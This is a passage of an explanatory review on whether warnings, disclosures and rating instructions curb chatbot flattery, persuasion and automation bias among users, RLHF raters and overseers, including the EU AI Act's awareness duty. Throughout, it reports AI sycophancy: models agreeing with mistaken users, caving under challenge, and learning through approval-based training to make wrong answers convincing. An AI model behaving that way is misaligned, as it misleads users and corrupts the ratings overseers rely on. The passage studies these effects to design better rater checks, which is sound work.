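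Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works through feelings that a warning does not change. Their labels lowered trust but left users feeling just as understood and cared for. The researchers cite earlier work in which insincere flattery still affected people who had recognised it as insincere. They also suggest that users didn't think the warning applied to them, as the bias blind spot would predict.

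Self-image, rather than any special power of flattery, could explain the difference. People may defend the belief that they treated a friend well more strongly than they defend a view about zoning. Marvel and Ju's result is some evidence against this explanation, since labels also failed to reduce the effects of sycophancy in political conversations. However, they measured overconfidence, and confidence in one's own opinion may be part of self-image too.

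The persuasion studies may also have been better able to detect a benefit. They measured the same opinion before and after the conversation, so researchers could account for each person's starting point. Ibrahim and colleagues asked only afterwards, and every participant described a different conflict. Some had probably behaved much worse than others, which added variation unrelated to the chatbot. But precision does not explain the whole difference. Revealing the chatbot's instructions reduced its influence by 0.25 standard deviations, and the intervals for the flattery warnings exclude a benefit that large.

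The measures also capture different things. A persuasive chatbot is meant to change people's opinions, while a flattering one leaves their opinions the same and may make them more certain. A warning can't do much to reduce attitude change if the chatbot caused little of it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policy questions with a chatbot that was objective, mildly sycophantic, strongly sycophantic or given no special instructions. How often people changed their opinions did not differ significantly between chatbots, but those who talked to the objective one were more likely to lose confidence than those whose chatbot had no special instructions. With about 50 people per group, the study could have missed moderate effects on opinion, but it suggests that confidence is the better outcome to measure in tests of flattery.

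People's impressions of a chatbot are a poor substitute for either measure. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, found that differences in how much people's opinions changed did not show up in how persuasive they thought the AI had been. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) similarly found that people who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI relied on an assistant more but did not trust it more. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the second study to support another explanation for their result, that a label may make users rely on a system more by giving them a false sense that they understand it. This evidence is weak because people who know more about AI may rely on it for other reasons.

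Visible intent is the best-supported explanation, but these experiments cannot separate it from the difference between flattery and argument, because none of the messages about flattery revealed a motive. A direct test would repeat the conversations about personal conflicts with a banner quoting the chatbot's instruction to take the user's side. If the flattery still had its full effect, the problem would lie in flattery itself rather than in the wording of the warnings.

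### From users' beliefs to raters' scores

Raters have less at stake than these users did. Someone comparing two answers to a stranger's question about antibiotics is not defending their own conduct or being flattered themselves. If self-image makes flattery resistant to warnings, warnings should work better on raters than on users. The difference will be smaller if flattery works by making an answer feel pleasant or supportive, because a rater may enjoy that on the user's behalf.

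RLHF also differs from these experiments in which outcome matters. In the experiments, a user who rated the chatbot lower but still believed its flattery had not benefited. In RLHF, only the rating matters, because developers train the model on it and not on what the rater privately believes. The longer flattery warning did lower users' ratings of the chatbot's response quality, by 0.14 standard deviations.

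A drop of that size could matter in training. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the answer that agrees with the mistaken user about antibiotics, and a warning lowers that answer's score by 0.14 standard deviations without affecting the other answer. If the two answers' scores are independent and normally distributed, the share who prefer the agreeing answer falls to about 56%. Under the assumptions of the earlier training example, the trained model would agree with the mistaken user about 46% of the time instead of 65%. But if the warning lowered both scores equally, the share would stay at 60% and the trained model would be no different.

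Users may have rated the flattering chatbot lower because they recognised its flattery, or because the warning banner made them suspicious of any chatbot. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations because no warned group talked to a balanced AI, so they don't show that warnings help people tell good answers from bad ones.

Naveed and Fain's study shows why the missing comparison matters. Without any warning, users found the objective chatbot less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Yet when a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions, it was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the chatbot without special instructions and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. A useful warning would have to narrow the gap in approval between accurate and flattering answers, not lower the ratings of both equally.

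*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) offers a model for the missing comparison. It compares a chatbot that affirms the user's views with a neutral one that presents several perspectives, and two of its experiments add a chatbot that challenges the user. Researchers could warn half of the people in each group and test whether the warning lowers ratings of the affirming chatbot more than ratings of the others. The chatbots would also need to discuss questions with known answers, and some of their affirmations would have to be correct.

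Such a trial would have to be large if each person judged only one answer. Detecting a drop of 0.14 standard deviations between a warned and an unwarned group requires about 800 people in each. Detecting a drop that is 0.14 standard deviations larger for flattering answers than for balanced ones requires about 1,600 people in each of four groups, or 6,400 in total. The trial could be much smaller if each rater scored many answers of both kinds, because the analyst could then compare the same rater's marks for the two kinds.

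The persuasion experiments have the same gap, because it is hard to tell whether a person who moved six points towards a policy judged it better than one who moved 13. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr instructed their chatbot to use facts and evidence, so some of the people who resisted it may have dismissed sound arguments. They note that public bodies might want to use chatbots to inform people and would lose some influence if they disclosed that aim. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, warned participants' general trust in generative AI did not fall significantly. This is mildly reassuring, but people can still trust AI in general while being too suspicious of a particular chatbot.

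*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that a model with measurably sycophantic language still improved people's accuracy on questions that had correct answers. Making the model more sycophantic weakened its tendency to bring different people's choices closer together, but on average the information in its advice outweighed the effect of the flattery. An overseer who responded to a warning about flattery by ignoring such a system would make more mistakes.

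Overseers resemble the participants in the persuasion experiments more than raters do. A bank employee who reads an AI system's case for refusing a loan faces an argument for a particular conclusion, much like the participants who discussed housing or taxes. But the employee can check the applicant's records, and most AI systems used at work haven't been told to hide a goal. Orchinik and Rand caution that their warning may work differently on factual questions, since their political questions had reasonable arguments on both sides.

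Most of the answers that raters compare come from models that nobody has instructed to persuade them, so the most effective disclosure would usually be false if a programme gave it to its raters. A programme could accurately tell them that training rewards the model for answers people approve of, and that the model may therefore have learned to make wrong answers convincing. Like the successful warnings, this message gives people a reason to expect an attempt to influence them, but no experiment described here has tested it on raters.

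Raters would also have to notice the message and keep it in mind. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* that only about 42% of people in a German experiment who read a nutrition text with an AI label recalled any mention of a source. A rating programme can make people read a warning before they start work, but it can't easily stop them from ignoring it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants had one conversation, and the researchers expect that a disclosure's effect may weaken as people get used to it. A contractor who sees the same banner above several hundred answers a week would have far more opportunity to stop noticing it.

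Raters have one advantage over people in a single chat because they often see two answers side by side. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied Reddit discussions in which ChatGPT users described how they had spotted sycophancy. Some had put the same question to another AI system, and others had noticed that ChatGPT changed its position when they reworded a question. Comparing answers this way helps raters only if the answers differ. If both accept the false claim that antibiotics shorten a cold, the rater may take their agreement as confirmation.

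## Warning reviewers that automated advice may be wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it enough. Because of it, an AI system can mislead people with wrong advice even if it doesn't flatter or persuade them. The usual remedy is a notice or short lesson saying that the system makes mistakes. In experiments, such warnings have tended to make people accept wrong advice somewhat less often, but have only sometimes made them better at telling wrong advice from right. Even so, European Union law will soon require that people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to stay aware of the bias.

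### Two kinds of error

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. A bank employee might refuse a loan because an AI system recommended refusal, although the applicant's records would have revealed the mistake. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The employee may overlook a forged payslip in an application that the system did not flag as suspicious.

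A warning that "the AI may be wrong" is better suited to preventing employees from accepting an incorrect recommendation, because they have something specific to doubt. To catch a problem the system missed, they have to search where it has reported nothing. Experiments on warnings have concentrated on the acceptance of incorrect recommendations, which is common. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* mentions Wharton research in which people accepted incorrect AI answers 80% of the time.

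Raters face automation bias most directly when they are asked to confirm or correct a label suggested by an AI. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which reports an experiment on correcting such suggestions, also reviews earlier research on the practice. According to that research, people working from suggestions make more systematic errors than people labelling unaided, and agreement among raters may not expose these errors.

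### How a reliable system discourages checking

Checking takes time, and reviewers of a good system seldom find errors. If 1% of a system's outputs are wrong, about 60% of reviewers will find no error in their first 50 checks, even if they would recognise every error they saw. Each check that finds nothing gives them a reason to check less. Checking less is partly sensible, since a system that is right 99% of the time needs less scrutiny than one that is right 80% of the time. But a reviewer who has stopped checking won't notice if the system gets worse.

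The order in which people see a system's successes and failures also affects how much they rely on it. Beck and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Nourani and others in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. They also cite 2015 research by Dietvorst and others in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it, even though it outperformed humans. Two equally careful reviewers may therefore check the same system very differently, depending on how soon each sees an error.

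### A warning beside every answer

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested a notice modelled on one that ChatGPT carried in 2023. They showed 419 people from Prolific 18 general-knowledge questions with answers written by GPT-3.5. Six of the answers were accurate, six contained a subtle fabrication and six an obvious one. In one case, the subtle version changed a colour from white to pale violet, while the obvious version changed it to neon green and said space agencies kept this secret. About half of the participants saw this tag with every answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts."

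Participants rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a fabrication as recognised if the participant gave it a 1 or a 2.

| Answer | Average rating, no warning → warning | Fabrications recognised, no warning → warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.98 → 4.00 | |
| Subtle fabrication | 3.29 → 3.13 | 25% → 32% |
| Obvious fabrication | 2.56 → 2.30 | 48% → 57% |

The warning lowered ratings of false answers and left ratings of accurate ones almost unchanged, so it did more than make people suspicious of every answer. The gap in ratings between accurate answers and subtle fabrications grew by about a quarter. This is the clearest evidence that a general warning can help people tell accurate answers from false ones, although warned participants still missed two-thirds of the subtle fabrications.

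The test favored the warning in one respect, because two-thirds of the answers were false. The tag was therefore usually right, and a participant who had just read about neon green had good reason to take it seriously. In most rating work, most answers are right, so the same tag would usually be a false alarm.

Nahar and colleagues also gave participants "like" and "dislike" buttons, modelled on ChatGPT's feedback buttons. The warning raised the share of answers that people disliked from 27% to 31%, mainly because they disliked more of the fabrications. It had no significant effect on likes. People pressed the buttons before rating accuracy, and they may like an answer for its tone or topic. A developer who trained a model on likes alone might therefore gain little from the warning, even though it helped people recognise false answers.

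### Lessons, disclaimers and instructions

Three other experiments tested people who had to decide whether to follow an AI's advice. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested 36 Estonian students in their last year of school on eight mathematical puzzles, which came with ChatGPT's solutions. Four of the solutions were wrong. Before starting, 19 of the students spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT works, what mistakes it makes and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real errors. The others read only a short general introduction.

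In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 online workers answer two difficult logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". Two other groups saw advice changed in other ways, such as with uncertain words highlighted.

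In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), 131 people sorted images with help from what they believed was an AI. Some judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated, and others sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to work out from examples. The researchers told one group to stay cautious, trust their intuition about possible errors and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice. They told the other group that the system was very good but could make some errors, and that they should use its advice.

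The table shows how often people accepted wrong advice and rejected right advice. The last column gives their discrimination (d′), calculated from those rates. For the beans, accepting advice means moving more than halfway towards it. Bo and colleagues counted only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer, so the rates are best compared within each row.

| Experiment | Wrong advice accepted, unwarned → warned | Right advice rejected, unwarned → warned | d′, unwarned → warned |
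|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru, lesson | 56% → 49% | 19% → 37% | 0.73 → 0.37 |
| Bo and colleagues, disclaimer, logic | 56% → 44% | 34% → 29% | 0.26 → 0.70 |
| Bo and colleagues, disclaimer, beans | 61% → 53% | 20% → 26% | 0.56 → 0.57 |
| Peters and Scharlau, instruction | 46% → 44% | 14% → 15% | 1.17 → 1.19 |

In every row, people who were warned accepted wrong advice less often, though the difference was often little larger than chance could explain. In three of the four rows, they also rejected right advice more often. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong clearly improved only on the logic questions.

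The evidence for that one success is weak. Bo and colleagues measured how much more often people followed good advice than bad, and compared this ratio between the unwarned group and each of the others. They made twelve such comparisons, including separate ones for each of three definitions of relying on advice about the beans. Only the disclaimer's effect on the logic questions was significant (p = .04), and that result is based on two questions. None of the changes to the advice significantly improved people's final accuracy on either task.

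It is also uncertain whether the lesson failed. Puppart and Aru's results are compatible with anything from a 27-point fall to a 13-point rise in the acceptance of wrong advice. The increase in rejected right advice was statistically significant, but its size is also very uncertain because there were so few students. Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson made students generally averse to ChatGPT, because that should also have reduced their acceptance of wrong advice. But acceptance of wrong advice did fall by seven points, and the experiment was too small to tell whether the fall was real, so general aversion remains a plausible explanation.

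The instruction to be cautious had the fairest test of the three, with more than 28,000 judgements, and it had almost no effect. A more sensitive measure compared each person's accuracy with and without advice. By that measure, cautioned people gained slightly less from correct advice and lost almost as much from wrong advice. However, the other group had also been told that the system could make errors, so the test compared a stronger warning with a milder one and can't show how a warning compares with none.

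### Why doubt is often not enough

A person who doubts advice still has to find out whether it is wrong. Students in Puppart and Aru's study rejected wrong solutions 69 times, but then chose the right answer only 22 times. With four options left, guessing would have produced about 17 right answers. Students who rejected a right solution could not then choose the right answer, because the researchers had removed it from the options.

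Slower decisions did not solve the problem, because extra time seems to have gone with more rejection in general. Students who spent longer on wrong solutions accepted fewer of them, which Puppart and Aru take as a sign that over-reliance comes partly from fast thinking. But students who spent longer on correct solutions also rejected more of them. The lesson made no detectable difference to how long students took.

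Another explanation is that the warning contained nothing new to the students, who may have already known that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Those who read about its limitations did not report learning significantly more about them than the others did.

More specific information has worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 study by Chiang and Yin in which a short text explaining that the system performed worse on unfamiliar data significantly reduced over-reliance. Unlike a general warning, this tells people when to doubt the advice. Specificity isn't always necessary, since they also cite a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text about AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

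People can also learn to be selective about which questions they ask a chatbot. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues used either a short animation or a set of images to teach Australian adults without a university education about using ChatGPT for health questions. Both formats lowered people's intention to ask it higher-risk questions but didn't change their intention to ask lower-risk ones. The trial measured intentions, though, and didn't test whether people could recognise a wrong answer.

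Longer teaching may help more. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports promising results from a school workshop on AI, which pupils attended two days before a test on science problems. The evidence is limited because the researchers assigned pupils by class timetable rather than at random, and all the pupils came from one school.

### Hearing about failures and living through them

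Warning people that a system can fail may affect them less than letting them see it fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey compared the two in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008). They trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some were only told that the aid could be wrong, while others also saw it make wrong diagnoses during training. Those who had seen it fail later looked up more of the information they needed to verify its advice, though their checking was still incomplete. The experiment is good evidence about checking, but 24 people are too few to show how much seeing failures reduced errors.

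Peters and Scharlau gave all their participants advice whose accuracy started at about 90%, fell in steps to 75%, 60% and 45%, and then returned to 90%. The researchers expected people to become better at rejecting wrong advice, but they performed no better after the period of low accuracy than before it. According to the paper's results and conclusion, people trusted the system less once its accuracy had fallen below 75%, and their trust did not recover (the abstract reports the opposite change in trust). Participants kept using the advice much as before.

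One likely reason for the difference is that the people running the industrial process could look up readings to test a diagnosis. The people sorting images had only the image, and Peters and Scharlau did not establish whether these participants could recognise individual errors. Experiencing failures can teach people to check advice only if they learn that a failure has occurred and can check the next case. A bank could meet both conditions by placing a few known errors among an employee's cases and afterwards showing the employee which records would have revealed them.

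The people in these experiments were students and online volunteers, who had little to lose from mistakes. Evidence about professionals is less direct. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 study by Jacobs and others in which clinicians who were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose the treatment an AI recommended than those who were extremely familiar with it. But the two groups may also have differed in other ways. The intelligence analysts who took a half-hour course on AI-generated images improved, but the course went beyond a warning and taught them how to tell such images from photographs.

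### The awareness duty in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in credit scoring and education. Under Article 14(4)(b), the company that provides such a system must deliver it so that overseers can "remain aware" that they may tend to rely on its output automatically or too much. The duty concerns people who oversee a system in use, so it does not cover raters who label training data. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this provision is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

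The duty does not apply yet, because the EU amended the Act shortly before the original start date of 2 August 2026. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the new date covers the first three sections of Chapter III, which include Article 14. High-risk systems that fall under EU product-safety law have until 2 August 2028.

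Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act calls for awareness of automation bias when its aim is to reduce it. A lighter workload might reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it, but Article 14(4)(b) does not mention such measures. They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to issue a notice. Such a notice may do little, since in the experiments a general caution at the start of the work barely helped the people sorting images.

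Another problem is that the duty falls only on the system's provider. The provider controls the system's design and instructions, but a bank that uses the system decides how many cases each employee reviews, how much training they receive and whether they answer for their decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the bank should share the duty. Article 26(2) already requires the bank to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

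Enforcement will be difficult because awareness is a state of mind, and a single wrong decision can't prove automation bias. People may also disagree about which decision was right. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider counts a selection as unfair if one group's success rate is below 80% of another's. If four of ten men and three of ten women get interviews, the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The employer might still reasonably judge the selection fair, since interviewing one more woman would have made the rates equal. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what overseers knew about the bias and how quickly they made each decision.

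The Act names automation bias but not its opposite, undue distrust of AI. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may therefore encourage overseers to reject too many recommendations, harming the companies that use the systems and the people affected by the decisions. If a bank's system were right in 950 of 1,000 cases and warned employees reacted as Puppart and Aru's students did, they would reject about four more wrong recommendations and about 168 more right ones. However, we can't predict how a bank's staff would behave from a study of nineteen students.

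There is still a good case for the duty. People who don't know about a bias have no reason to guard against it, and Nahar and colleagues found that even a general warning can help people recognise false answers without making them doubt true ones. Laux and Ruschemeier accept that the modest wording may reflect how little researchers know about the remedies, and that a fixed list of measures would not suit every system. They also argue that a notice that changes nothing would not satisfy Article 14, which requires oversight to be effective. In some settings, lawmakers may reasonably accept that a person will sometimes overrule a correct system, rather than let the system in effect make the decision.

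Much will depend on what providers tell overseers. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards accompanying the Act refer to the latest research on automation bias, so that the expected measures change with the evidence. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests giving users plain reports of how a model is likely to behave, because few people can interpret a score on a technical test. For example, the provider of a loan system could report that the system often misjudges applicants with irregular income, and name the records that would reveal the mistake. An employee could then check those cases more closely and spend less time on the rest.

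## Writing rating instructions: a caution or a procedure

Rating instructions can give raters a caution, such as "don't let flattery sway you", or a procedure, such as "look up the user's main claim before you choose". In the best-known experiment to compare the two, only the procedure reduced bias. But the task in that experiment had no right answers, so it could not measure accuracy. In a later experiment on paid crowd workers, procedures of this kind did not clearly improve accuracy.

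### The same study with the opposite result

Lord, Lepper and Preston published the comparison in 1984 as *Considering the Opposite*. They recruited students with firm views for or against the death penalty and gave them descriptions of two studies, one finding that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. The students judged how well each study had been done and how convincing it was, then reported whether their own views had changed. In an earlier experiment of this kind, each side found fault with the study that contradicted its view, accepted the one that supported it, and came away with more extreme views.

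The researchers asked one group of students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and to weigh the evidence as a judge or juror would. These students still favoured the study that supported their side. Another group had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have given the same rating if exactly the same study had produced the opposite result. This group rated the two studies much more evenly, and their views did not become more extreme.

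In a second experiment, students chose interview questions to learn about a stranger's personality. People who want to know whether someone is outgoing tend to ask questions that would make almost anyone look outgoing. Materials that brought the opposite personality to mind reduced this tendency more than a request to be fair did.

When students find a flaw in a study whose result they dislike, the flaw is often real, so they feel they have already been fair. Imagining that the same method had produced the opposite result makes them reconsider the method and shows whether the flaw would still have mattered to them. They also don't have to estimate the size of their bias, which is the hardest of Wilson and Brekke's conditions to meet.

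A rater could ask the same kind of question about the answer that accepts the claim about antibiotics and colds. If the user had written that antibiotics do nothing for a cold, would this answer deserve the same mark for accuracy? The user's opinion doesn't change the facts, so a different mark is a sign of bias. The question would also show whether a rater had overcorrected and was marking answers down for agreeing with the user.

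It would not catch a rater who believes that antibiotics cure colds. That rater would give a high mark to an answer that said so, whatever the user thought. Lord and colleagues measured whether students applied the same standard to both sides, and people can apply a mistaken standard consistently.

Other researchers have found benefits from a related exercise, in which people look for reasons their first thought may be wrong. In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people answer two-option general-knowledge questions and say how sure they were. People's confidence matched their accuracy better when they wrote a reason against their chosen answer, but not when they wrote one in favour. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), asked German car experts to value a used car after hearing a suggested price. The price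 had less influence on experts who first had to think of arguments against it.

Asking for more reasons can increase bias. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker asked people to list ways an event could have turned out differently. Those who had to list ten showed more hindsight bias, apparently because they struggled to think of so many and concluded that the outcome had been likely all along. Instructions to raters should therefore ask for only one or two reasons.

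### Paid workers who considered the opposite

The participants in those experiments were mostly students. *The Influences of Task Design on Crowdsourced Judgement* (Duan, Ho and Yin, 2022) tested similar exercises in two experiments, with 949 and 910 Mechanical Turk workers. Workers read six facts about a criminal defendant, including age, race and current charge, and estimated the chance that the person would reoffend within two years. They earned up to five cents extra per case for accuracy.

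The researchers randomly assigned workers to one of seven versions of the task. Three versions asked them to think again after a first estimate:

- Workers who had put the risk above 50% considered whether it might be below, or the reverse, and picked out facts that supported the other view.
- Workers judged an invented defendant with the same profile but a different race, then returned to the original.
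- Workers spent at least 15 seconds looking at the case in more depth.

Three other versions showed workers what earlier participants had predicted, what a statistical model predicted, or whether the defendant had reoffended. The last version was the plain task.

Accuracy did not differ significantly among the seven versions in either experiment (p = 0.18 and 0.09). Workers did predict a new offence more readily in some versions than in others. In the first experiment, those who had to take another 15 seconds predicted fewer offences than those who did the plain task, but were not clearly more accurate.

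The exercise with the changed race is the closest to Lord and colleagues' question, and it did not make judgements fairer. There was little unfairness to remove on ordinary cases, where workers who did the plain task predicted reoffending only 1.3 percentage points more often for Black defendants than for white ones. After the exercise the gap was 6.5 points, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also included profiles on which earlier participants had strongly favoured defendants of their own race. On these, workers who saw predictions from a model built to make false accusations equally often for both races judged more evenly than workers who did either of the first two exercises.

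These results are weaker evidence against considering the opposite than they first appear. The typical worker in every group was right only about half the time, and even learning the true outcome after each case did not clearly help. Six facts about a person are little help in predicting the next two years, so workers who doubted their first estimate had nothing to check it against, whereas a rater who doubts a claim about antibiotics can look it up. The workers also committed to an estimate before they considered the alternative, while the death-penalty students had the question in mind as they judged each study. With about 135 people in each group, the experiments could have missed a small gain.

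Duan and colleagues also found that the versions of the task had stronger effects on workers who did well on a test of reflective thinking. If raters are like these workers, an instruction to think again may mainly affect those who already tend to reflect on their answers.

### Workers who mistake their own opinions for neutral ones

A closer parallel to a warning for raters comes from *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments* (Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju, 2019), which examines whether crowd workers' own opinions affect their labels. *LimitBias!*, an earlier short paper by the same researchers, describes the task design. Workers label the wording of statements on ten controversial topics, such as abortion and feminism, as biased or neutral. Each topic has two statements on either side of the argument. The instructions explain what counts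 as biased wording and give several examples. Afterwards, workers say how far they agree with a central claim on each topic, so the researchers can compare their opinions with their labels.

Workers with strong opinions were more likely to label a statement neutral if they agreed with it. Experienced workers showed the same bias. Written rules with examples were therefore not enough to keep opinions out of the labels, even though the question was about wording, not who was right.

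Hube and colleagues then tried several remedies. One reminded workers that their opinions might influence their labels. Another, called social projection, asked them for the label they thought most other workers would give. The researchers concluded that this kind of bias can be reduced and the data improved.

That is encouraging for anyone who writes instructions, but a reminder can correct this bias more easily than it could correct a bias toward flattery. Workers know what they think about abortion, so they know which statements they are likely to let through. A rater often can't tell whether a compliment to the user raised or lowered the score they gave. Social projection could even do harm in RLHF. If most raters prefer the flattering answer, a rater who correctly predicts their choice will repeat their bias.

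In a paper in *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* (Hettiachchi, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021), Ho and Yin sort remedies for crowd workers' biases by when they are used. Before labelling, a programme can make workers aware of their biases or give them a break. During labelling, it can provide a checklist or if-then rules, and afterwards it can ask workers to review their own labels. Ho and Yin call for randomised experiments on tasks known to produce biased labels, which would measure the benefits of these remedies as well as the money and time they take and any burnout they cause. The results on crime predictions and political statements do not show how much a warning would change the accuracy of people who compare AI answers.

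### Biases that no instruction will fix

Flattery is one of many influences on a rater, and the task's design causes some of the others. *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, by Draws, Rieger and colleagues, adapts twelve questions that Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony wrote for business decisions. The checklist is meant for task designers to use before they collect any labels. The table shortens five of the questions and applies them to rating AI answers.

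| Bias | Question for the task's designer | How it might arise in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Does anyone gain by judging in a certain way or with little effort? | Pay per comparison rewards choosing after the first paragraph |
| Bandwagon effect | Can workers see what others decided? | The screen shows a previous rater's choice |
| Salience | Could something prominent but irrelevant sway them? | One answer has bold headings |
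| Anchoring | Could one item become the reference point for the next? | A terrible first answer makes a mediocre second one look good |
| Overconfidence | Could workers overestimate their ability? | A rater without medical training approves a drug dose |

Adding a sentence to the guide would be a poor remedy for most of these problems. Hiding the previous rater's choice is easier than asking people to ignore it, and a rater who lacks medical knowledge needs a way to pass the item to someone else.

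Draws and colleagues suggest that designers who suspect a bias should measure it, change the task, or at least record the problem alongside the data. To see whether workers judge products they like as more relevant, a designer could ask how much they like each product. A rating programme could likewise ask raters how pleasant an answer's tone was, then check on gold items whether wrong answers with a pleasant tone get higher marks for accuracy than wrong answers with an unpleasant one. They applied the checklist to earlier crowdsourcing studies and found that most were open to at least some of these biases but rarely considered them. That is a good reason to use the checklist, though it doesn't show that using it improves labels.

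### What developers tell their raters

Few of the rating instructions behind today's models are public. Lambert describes them as complicated documents full of corner cases and priorities, which the developer and the data company agree on before work starts. He notes that, as of 2026, no developer has released an open model with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He cites the guide OpenAI released for InstructGPT as a public example.

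That guide gives raters specific instructions as well as a general appeal to be careful. It says a helpful answer is not overly long or rambling and does not repeat information from the question. It also has a rule for users who are wrong. If someone asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should refute the premise rather than say that the reason is unclear. A rater can apply this rule directly to the question about antibiotics, but the rule doesn't cover praise or agreement with a user's opinion about taste or morals.

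Ouyang and colleagues instructed raters to reward "epistemic humility", or openness about uncertainty. The trained model then hedged too much, sometimes responding that a simple question had no single answer when it had a fairly clear one. The researchers suspected that the instruction was partly to blame, because raters may have rewarded hedging and the reward model learned to reward it too. If so, the instruction caused an overcorrection that reached the finished model.

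The model also sometimes accepted false premises, despite the rule against doing so. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that too few training prompts contained false premises. If so, raters rarely had a chance to apply the rule, and it would have had little effect on training. Both explanations remain guesses, because OpenAI did not train a second model on labels collected under different instructions.

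The order of priorities may matter more than any single rule. OpenAI asked raters to put helpfulness to the user first when they labeled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished models. A rater who correctly followed the training instruction could choose a warm and useful answer over a more accurate one, and a warning about flattery would then conflict with that instruction.

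For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (Bai and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic instead largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant. Sharma and colleagues found a modest preference for agreement in labels from this dataset. Comparing the two companies' labels wouldn't establish whether a rule about false premises weakens that preference, because their raters also differed in training, selection and the models they judged.

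### How much a line or an example can change

A short addition to the instructions can shift paid workers' labels. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap and colleagues had crowd workers judge whether tweets were offensive. They told some workers when a tweet was probably in African American English, a dialect in which some words that outsiders find rude are ordinary. These workers were significantly less likely to call such tweets offensive. The information gave them a reason to read the words differently, which a request to avoid racial bias would not have done. But the study had no independent set of correct labels, so it can't show how many of the changed judgements were improvements.

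Examples also have a strong effect, and they can teach the wrong lesson. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar et al., 2022) examined the instructions for 14 datasets in which crowd workers had written test questions for language models. The examples in the instructions often followed a pattern, and the workers reproduced it in their own questions. Raters choose between answers rather than write questions, but they may pick up patterns in the same way. If every bad answer in a guide is both friendly and wrong, raters could learn that friendly answers are wrong. A guide should include a friendly answer that is right and a blunt one that is wrong, as should a test of raters.

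More examples and rules also give raters more to remember. Pandey and Purohit, in another paper from the 2021 workshop, note that volunteers who read clear definitions at the start of a job may forget them as they work, and may rely on whatever they labelled most recently. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023) draws on earlier work that separates disagreements due to personal experience from those due to unclear items or instructions. Better wording can resolve only the second kind. A programme should therefore use its limited space for rules that raters can apply, and put the most important ones next to the answers instead of deep in the guide.

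### From a warning to a three-step check

Suppose a guide contains this warning:

> Raters often prefer answers that flatter the user. Please be objective and do not let flattery affect your rating.

It names an influence and asks for fairness, which is the kind of request that failed in the death-penalty experiment. A version that raters can carry out might read:

> 1. Write down the main factual claim in the user's message. Look it up and paste a link to your source.
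> 2. Decide which answer you prefer, then write one reason why it might be wrong.
> 3. Imagine the user had claimed the opposite. If that would change how you mark either answer for accuracy, check your source again and re-mark both.

For the question about colds, the rater writes down the claim "antibiotics shorten a cold" and reads on a health service's page that antibiotics don't act on viruses. In the second step, a rater who still leans towards the friendlier answer has an obvious reason to state. In the third, the rater imagines a user who doubts that antibiotics help. The friendly answer would now contradict the user and still be wrong, so its accuracy mark should stay low.

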